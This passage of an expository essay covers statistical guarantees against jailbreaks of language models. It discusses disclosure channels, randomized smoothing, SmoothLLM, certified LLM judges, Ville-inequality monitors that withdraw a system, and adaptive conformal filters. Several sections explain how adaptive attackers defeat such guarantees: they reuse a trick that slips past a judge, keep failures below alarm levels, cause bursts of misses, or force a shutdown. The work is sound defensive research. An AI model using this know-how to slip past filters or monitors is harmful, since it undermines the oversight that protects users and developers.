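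Anthropic opened a less restrictive channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks after the Fable 5 episode. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, report it to other affected companies, and publish it after settling the timing with Anthropic.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to offer such channels all year and for every serious kind of harm, with published grading criteria. In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988. It would grade each jailbreak, notify all affected developers at once and keep the details secret for a limited time while they fix it, after which the finder could publish. Google has objected to disclosure programmes for jailbreaks, arguing that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term effort across disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some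 methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples.

The clearinghouse would also publish how long each developer took to fix the jailbreaks it received, which would help estimate whether developers can patch jailbreaks faster than users copy them. The clearinghouse would not reveal how many attempts it took to find the reported jailbreaks. Its large store of working jailbreaks would also be a target for thieves.

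Publishing a jailbreak makes it more dangerous even though the model's behavior doesn't change. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks accounts for this by scoring how easily an attacker can obtain the jailbreak, along with how much it adds to the attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on and how easily someone can turn it into an attack. A public technique gets the full score for ease of obtaining it, while one that took months of specialist work and that a trusted finder keeps confidential can score zero. CNAS proposes a similar criterion called diffusion, which distinguishes publishing a technique from publishing a ready-made prompt.

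### What a patch does to an earlier certificate

Once a developer patches a model or its filters, the system in use is no longer the one the developer tested. On the strict view from nuclear engineering, the count of clean tests restarts at zero. This is unnecessary if the patch only adds a filter that can only block outputs and everything else stays the same, because no prompt becomes more likely to produce harmful output. The old upper bound on the failure rate then remains valid for the old test profile, although it may be higher than necessary.

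Few real patches are that simple. A retrained filter may let through something the old one caught, and a blocked request that goes to another model, as with Fable 5, may fail there. If the certificate also counts refusals of harmless requests as failures, a stricter filter can raise the failure rate being certified.

A developer who wants to claim a lower failure rate after the patch needs fresh tests, because the patch was designed to remove the failures found by the old ones. Suppose that a model has 1,000 unrelated weaknesses and that a prompt drawn from the test profile triggers each one with probability 2 in a million. The failure rate is 0.2%, so 10,000 tests find about 20 failures, nearly all from different weaknesses. The developer fixes those 20 weaknesses and repeats the same 10,000 tests without a failure. The rule of three now gives a 95% upper bound of 0.03%, but the true rate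 has only fallen to 0.196%.

If the 20 failures came from two common weaknesses instead, fixing both would remove nearly all the risk. The developer can tell these cases apart by counting the kinds of failure that appeared only once, as in Good-Turing estimation.

Automated tests on newly drawn prompts can renew a certificate for ordinary use within days. Renewing one for human attackers takes much longer, because attackers respond to the patch by switching to methods it doesn't cover, so their earlier success rate no longer describes them. At the pace of Anthropic's first bounty programme, which involved 183 people over two months, the 4,603 unsuccessful campaigns needed for a claim of 1 in 1,000 would take more than four years. Fable 5 got its new classifier after three weeks, and by September 2026 eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* was reporting on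 its successor, Fable 5.1.

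## Formal guarantees that allow for an adversary

A guarantee that also holds against untested attackers would be very useful to a developer who otherwise had to repeat months of human attacks after every patch. Some such guarantees exist, but each limits the attacker to small changes to a given input, to a stated distribution of attacks, or to a period when somebody is monitoring the system.

### Small changes to one image

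Randomized smoothing protects an image classifier against small changes to a picture. The defender adds random noise to many copies of the picture, classifies each copy and takes the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how large a change to the picture can be while this answer is guaranteed to stay the same.

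Suppose the classifier labels a noisy copy "cat" with probability p_A, which is above one half, and the noise in each pixel value is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. An attacker who moves the picture by a distance d moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by d. Many classifiers would give the original cloud the same p_A. The one that suffers most from the move has a flat boundary at right angles to it, and its probability of "cat" falls to

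Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ),

where Φ is the normal distribution function. This stays above one half as long as

d < σ Φ⁻¹(p_A).

No change smaller than this radius can alter the majority answer. The theorem holds for any classifier, including neural networks of any size.

The exact value of p_A can't be computed for a large network, so the defender calculates a lower bound from samples. This is the same binomial calculation as for the reactor software, applied to noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues draw N = 100,000 copies and accept a risk of α = 0.1% that the bound is wrong. If every copy gets the same label, the lower bound on p_A is α^(1/N), or 0.99993, and the radius is 3.8σ. Ten times as many copies would raise the radius only to about 4.35σ.

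The independence assumption holds here because the defender draws the noise. The attacker may choose the altered picture and know exactly how the classifier works, but cannot predict or influence the noise. The noisy copies of any given picture, altered or not, are therefore independent draws from a known distribution. In the certificates of earlier sections, the random draws were the users' inputs, which an attacker controls.

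Cohen and colleagues certified 500 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, at 110 seconds each:

| Size of the change | Correct despite any change of this size | Correct without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

These changes are small. A change of size 1.0 could turn one pixel value from black to white, or shift 1,000 pixel values by 8 steps each on a 255-step scale. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the noise samples support no guarantee beyond the radius, because for any larger change, some classifier with the same probabilities on the noisy copies would get the answer wrong.

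The 49% in the table is an ordinary success rate for pictures drawn at random from ImageNet. An attacker who can choose the starting picture can pick one of the other 51%. The guarantee therefore holds against an attacker who slightly alters a given picture, but not against one who searches for a picture that the classifier handles badly.

In everyday use, the defender may save time by drawing only about 100 copies and giving no answer when the vote is close. An attacker can exploit this by making close votes common, even inside the radius, so that the system stops answering.

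### Random typing errors as a defence

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adapted this idea to jailbreaks. Some automated attacks add a string of odd characters to a forbidden request. Robey and colleagues found that, for some kinds of random change, altering 10% of the string's characters cut the success rate below 1%. Their defence makes N copies of each prompt, randomly replaces some characters in each and sends all the copies to the model. It then returns a reply that agrees with the majority on whether the output is harmful.

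If an altered copy produces a harmless reply with probability b, the defence succeeds with probability

Σ (from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N) C(N, t) b^t (1 − b)^(N − t).

The copies are independent for the same reason as before, but calculating b requires an assumption about the attack. Robey and colleagues assumed that an attack string always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested this on two small open models, Llama 2 and Vicuna. The success rate declined exponentially as more characters changed, rather than dropping suddenly to zero. They therefore proposed a weaker condition, that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε once at least k characters have changed.

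In their worked example, a company accepts an ε of 5% and wants the defence to succeed at least 95% of the time. The attack's fitted success rate on Llama 2 after k random replacements is 0.292e^(−0.376k) + 0.013, which falls below 5% at k = 6. The prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attack string, and the defence replaces 24. At least six of the replacements fall within the string with probability 97.8%, so b is at least 0.95 × 0.978, or 0.929. Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest ten copies, which by the formula above would stop the attack more than 99.99% of the time, although the company requires only 95%.

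That figure is valid only if every attack string meets the condition, but the fitted curve is an average over many strings. Suppose 5% of strings survive any typing errors and the other 95% never do. The average success rate after the changes is still 5%, but the defence now stops only 95% of attacks, because all ten copies of a surviving string succeed together. An attacker who used only the surviving strings would succeed nearly every time.

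Kumarappan and Mehrotra limit their certificate to non-adaptive attackers, who cannot see the random changes or adjust the string while the defence is running. They also note that attacks in ordinary language need a higher k because they withstand more character changes than strings of odd characters do. In some cases no k is high enough. When the defence replaced a block of characters, the fitted attack success rate levelled off at about 4.3%, so no k could support an ε of 1%.

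The SmoothLLM certificate is much weaker than the one for images because it depends on how fragile the attack is, which the attacker decides. The theorem for images holds for every attack that keeps the change to the image within a set size.

### A stated distribution of attacks

Another approach is to specify a random process that generates attacks and put a bound on its success rate. Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, did this for conversations with several turns. They wrote 100 questions for each of 68 harmful goals and defined several random processes for combining the questions into conversations. For each goal and process they sampled 50 conversations, had GPT-4o judge the replies and calculated a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for the chance of a harmful reply. The table gives the median intervals for the 40 goals related to cybercrime:

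| Model | Random questions, some with a known jailbreak | Related questions | Questions that depend on earlier refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 12.3–37.1% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 22.9–50.8% | 31.8–60.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 47.2–75.3% | 54.3–81.3% |

The process in the right-hand column is adaptive because it chooses each question partly based on whether the model refused the last one. The binomial calculation still works because the process follows a fixed rule and starts each conversation afresh, like the frozen attacker described earlier. The bound applies only to attackers who follow that rule, and changing the process can make a large difference, as in the figures for Claude Sonnet 4.

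For a developer worried about other attackers, the lower ends of these intervals are more informative than the upper ends. If a simple program gets a harmful reply in at least 54% of conversations with DeepSeek-R1, an attacker free to use any method can do at least as well by running the same program. The upper limit of 7.1% for Nova Premier does not apply to other attackers, because a better one may succeed more often.

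*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) removes one source of uncertainty from such certificates. For a single prompt, its program goes through the model's possible replies, starting with the most probable, and separately adds up the probabilities of acceptable and violating replies. The chance of an acceptable reply must lie between the first total and one minus the second. Unlike a confidence interval, these limits are certain for that prompt. The method requires the model's exact word probabilities and an automatic check for violations.

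Wadhwa and colleagues still have to sample to draw conclusions about other prompts. They tested five open models on privacy, code security and toxic language, using hostile contexts drawn at random from a stated distribution. In every case, they found with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the contexts were risky, meaning that the chance of a violating reply exceeded a set threshold. This is again a lower limit, so it also holds for an attacker who can choose the context.

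### Certified judges and adaptive attackers

A developer can also certify the judge model that filters prompts or replies. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) had a program write the judge's instructions, then certified with 90% confidence that the judge missed no more than a chosen share of attacks.

The best of many sets of instructions may have done well by luck. To account for this, one method writes 20 sets in advance and divides the permitted risk of error by 20. Showing with 90% confidence that a judge misses fewer than 10% of attacks requires 22 attacks without a miss for a single set of instructions, but 51 for each of 20 candidates. A second method lets the program rewrite its instructions in response to earlier certificates, but gives it only limited information about the reserved test attacks. On fresh samples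 from the same datasets, every certified judge stayed within its target.

These methods allow for a developer who adapts to the test results. Jawad and colleagues state that their bound does not cover adaptive adversaries, and they tested repeated attacks separately with the Best-of-N method. With instructions from an optimiser without a certificate, 80% of attacks got through at least once within 40 attempts. With instructions certified at a miss rate of 10%, no more than 7% of attacks got through within 100 attempts.

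The second result is encouraging, but the same instructions blocked 42% of harmless inputs in the ordinary test on that dataset. The result also covers only one method of attack.

*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) bounds a judge's error rate using the same examples that trained it. A judge may fit its training examples too well, so the bound includes a penalty that grows with the number of bits needed to describe what the judge has learned. In one configuration, 80 bits are enough to describe the whole adjustment to a judge with 8 billion parameters. If that judge made no errors on 792 training examples, the formula would give a 95% upper bound of about 8% on its error rate. If it made no errors on 792 fresh examples, the rule of three would give a bound of 0.4%, but the developer would have to keep those examples out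 of training.

Lamb and colleagues point out that the independence assumption concerns how the test examples relate to later ones, regardless of their content. They obtained a usable bound for one of their datasets that consists entirely of jailbreak attempts. They add that any change in the distribution of prompts requires a new calculation.

This is correct, but a test set full of attacks measures performance on a fixed mix of attacks, and an adaptive attacker can change the mix. Suppose a judge misses 1% of the attempts in a large collection of jailbreaks, and all the misses use the same trick. Someone who draws from the collection at random gets through once in 100 attempts on average. Someone who can see which attempts get through will soon use the trick every time. The judge's miss rate then rises from 1% to 100%, the largest increase that the limit on changed inputs allows.

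### Tests that need no independence

All the guarantees so far rely on independent samples at some stage. A run with no failures can also support a claim when each trial depends on the earlier ones in any way, including through an attacker who reads every reply, but the claim must then be about conditional probabilities.

Let r_t be the probability that trial t fails, given everything that happened before it. Suppose that r_t is at least q at every trial, whatever the past. The probability of N successes is the probability that the first trial succeeds, times the probability that the second succeeds given that the first did, and so on. Each of these factors is at most 1 − q, so

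P(N successes) ≤ (1 − q)^N.

This is the same expression as in the independent case, so 4,603 clean trials are again enough to reject a rate of 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence. But this rejects only the claim that every trial had at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing. The chance may have been below that on one trial and above it on all the others.

A slightly longer argument bounds the average r_t. A score starts at 1, is divided by 1 − r_t after each success and drops to zero after a failure. Its expected value never rises above 1. After N straight successes, the score is 1/∏(1 − r_t), which is at least e^(Σ r_t). By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity with a mean of at most 1 reaches x with probability at most 1/x. The probability of N straight successes with an average r_t of at least q is therefore at most e^(−Nq). For q = 0.001 and 4,606 trials, this is just under 1%.

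The tester can bound the average chance of failure across the trials at 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence, even if an adaptive attacker chose every input. The bound covers only the trials that took place, so it does not conflict with the Klotz model, in which a system with a high overall failure rate could pass any number of tests. Once that system has succeeded, its chance of failing on the next trial is low, and the danger is in trials outside the failure-free run.

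Testers often want to check the results as they come in and stop when the evidence is strong enough. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, uses a test that permits this. The tester chooses a rate q to rule out and a lower reference rate p₀. A score starts at 1. After each success the tester multiplies it by (1 − p₀)/(1 − q), which is slightly above 1, and after each failure by p₀/q, which is below 1. Given the past, the expected multiplier is

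1 − (r_t − q)(q − p₀)/(q(1 − q)),

which is at most 1 whenever r_t is at least q.

A supermartingale is a process whose expected next value never exceeds its present value. Ville's inequality states that a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes it as a version of Markov's inequality that holds at all times at once. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains that Ville worked with betting strategies. In betting terms, someone who bets against a true hypothesis has at most a 1% chance of ever multiplying their stake by 100.

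To rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence, the score has to reach 100. If p₀ is 1 in 10,000, a run with no failures reaches 100 after 5,115 trials, about 500 more than in the fixed plan. One failure divides the score by ten and raises the total to 7,673 trials, compared with 6,636 for a tester who planned from the start to allow one failure. This method takes more trials, but the tester can check the score at any time and continue after a failure without raising the 1% risk of error.

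### After approval

Ville's inequality covers the testing period, however long it lasts. Singh's main theorem concerns what can happen afterwards if approval is final and the system is no longer observed.

Let p be the failure rate without an attack and v the higher rate under attack, and suppose the assessors approve an unattacked system with probability at least 1 − γ. If an attack has no effect on anything the assessors see before approval, it cannot change the chance of approval. Each later trial then fails with probability v instead of p. Over H later trials, the expected number of additional failures is at least

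H(v − p)(1 − γ).

Suppose a system fails once in 100,000 ordinary trials and the assessors require 4,603 trials without a failure. They approve it with probability 0.99999^4,603, or 95.5%. If attacks then succeed half the time over the next 10,000 trials, the expected number of failures beyond the 0.1 from ordinary use is 10,000 × 0.49999 × 0.955, or about 4,775.

A stricter test hardly helps. To certify a rate of 1 in 10,000, the assessors need 46,050 clean trials. The expected number of additional failures then falls to about 3,155, but only because 37% of systems as good as this one now fail the test.

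An attacker does not have to be cunning to meet the condition that an attack must leave no trace before approval. For a public chatbot, attackers who first arrive after release meet it automatically.

Singh also measured the effect on AI agents doing simulated banking tasks. After approval, the agents violated a security goal in 96 of 192 tasks under attack and in none of 191 tasks without an attack. One more task without an attack timed out, which Singh counted as a violation to be cautious. The estimated excess was 1.98 violations per four tasks, close to the 2 that the formula gives with v = 0.5 and p = 0.

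### Monitoring with the power to withdraw approval

The theorem no longer applies if somebody keeps watching and can stop the system. Singh proposes a monitor that reverses the same kind of score, so that it rises with each failure and falls with each success. A high score is then evidence that the failure rate exceeds a reference rate p₀. The monitor averages the scores for many possible higher rates, because the severity of an attack isn't known in advance. If the average reaches 1/α, the monitor stops the system permanently. By Ville's inequality, the monitor has a probability of at most α of ever stopping an unattacked system whose chance of failure never exceeds p₀.

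Attackers can't cause many failures beyond the reference rate without raising the score to the alarm level. Over a planned H trials, where H is at least 8, the number of failures exceeds p₀ times the number of trials run by at most

√(½H × [ln(H/α) + (1 − p₀)/(4p₀)]) + 1.

This holds for every possible sequence of outcomes, even if the attacker knows the rule and can see the score. Applied to the example above, with p₀ and α both set to 1%, it gives:

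| Later trials | Expected additional failures without monitoring | Limit on failures above the reference rate | Allowance for the reference rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,775 | 440 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 477,500 | 4,650 | 10,000 |

The system's ordinary failure rate is far below 1%, so an attacker can raise it to 1% without exceeding the reference rate. The last column shows the allowance for these failures. The last two columns add up to the limit on expected additional failures with monitoring. The limit above the reference rate grows roughly with the square root of the number of trials, while the allowance grows in direct proportion to it. The allowance therefore matters most in a heavily used service, and an operator can reduce it only by choosing a reference rate closer to the ordinary rate, which requires knowing the ordinary rate well.

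Singh tested the monitor in 48 deployments of 24 tasks each, against an attacker who knew its rule and current score. The average number of violations fell from 12.00 to 3.81 per deployment. The monitor stopped 45 of the 48 deployments, which also cut the average number of tasks run from 24.00 to 12.21, about half of what users had asked for.

Stopping early accounts for only part of the improvement. At the original rate of one violation for every two tasks, 12.21 tasks would have produced about 6.1 violations. The observed number was lower, which suggests that the attacker also held back to avoid an alarm. The monitor raised no false alarms in 48 deployments without an attack, which gives a 95% upper bound of 6.1% on the false-alarm rate in that setting.

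The guarantee requires a reliable record of every failure. If a chatbot's judge misses a new kind of harmful reply, the score stays too low and the monitor may never raise an alarm. Some failures also have to occur before an alarm, and stopping the system can't undo them. Singh's rule withdraws a service permanently, whereas Fable 5 returned after its withdrawal. Permanent withdrawal creates another risk, because someone who wants to shut a service down only has to cause enough visible failures.

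### Error rates over the long run

Other methods keep the long-run error rate near a target for any sequence of data, without stopping the system. They come from conformal prediction, in which a program gives a set of possible answers that should contain the true one with a chosen frequency. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) notes that the original methods typically require exchangeable data, which means data whose joint probability doesn't depend on their order. An attacker who responds to earlier results violates this requirement.

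Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replaced it with a correction after each prediction. Let c be the target error rate and a_t the error rate that the program aims for at step t. If the set misses the true answer, err_t is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The program then updates its aim:

a_(t+1) = a_t + η(c − err_t),

where η is a small step size. A miss lowers a_t and makes the next set wider, and a correct set raises it slightly. If a_t falls below zero, the program includes every possible answer and can't miss. If a_t rises above 1, the set is empty and has to miss. This keeps a_t between −η and 1 + η. Adding up the corrections over T steps shows that the average error rate differs from c by at most

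(max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + η)/(ηT).

With a target and starting value of 10% and the step size of 0.005 that Gibbs and Candès use, the bound is 181/T. After 10,000 predictions, the average error rate must therefore lie between 8.2% and 11.8%, even if an opponent chose all the data. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on forecasts of share price volatility with the same target. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, a version without corrections broke down during the 2008 financial crisis, while the corrected version kept its error rate close to 10%.

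A content filter could work similarly, becoming stricter after each harmful reply it misses and more lenient after each correct decision. Somebody would have to find out quickly which replies were harmful. To keep the guarantee against any attacker, the filter would also have to block everything at times, just as the program sometimes includes every possible answer. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) studies how much prediction error this kind of constraint adds.

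The guarantee allows errors to come in bursts. With the settings above, 1,800 predictions without a miss would raise a_t from 0.1 to 1, because the program keeps narrowing its sets until it misses. An adversary could then cause more than 200 misses in a row before a_t fell below zero. The average error rate over the whole period would be about 11%, which is within the guarantee.

A limit on the average error rate may be good enough for a chatbot that occasionally makes a rude remark. But once a filter has let working instructions for a weapon reach an attacker, a lower error rate in later months does not undo the harm.
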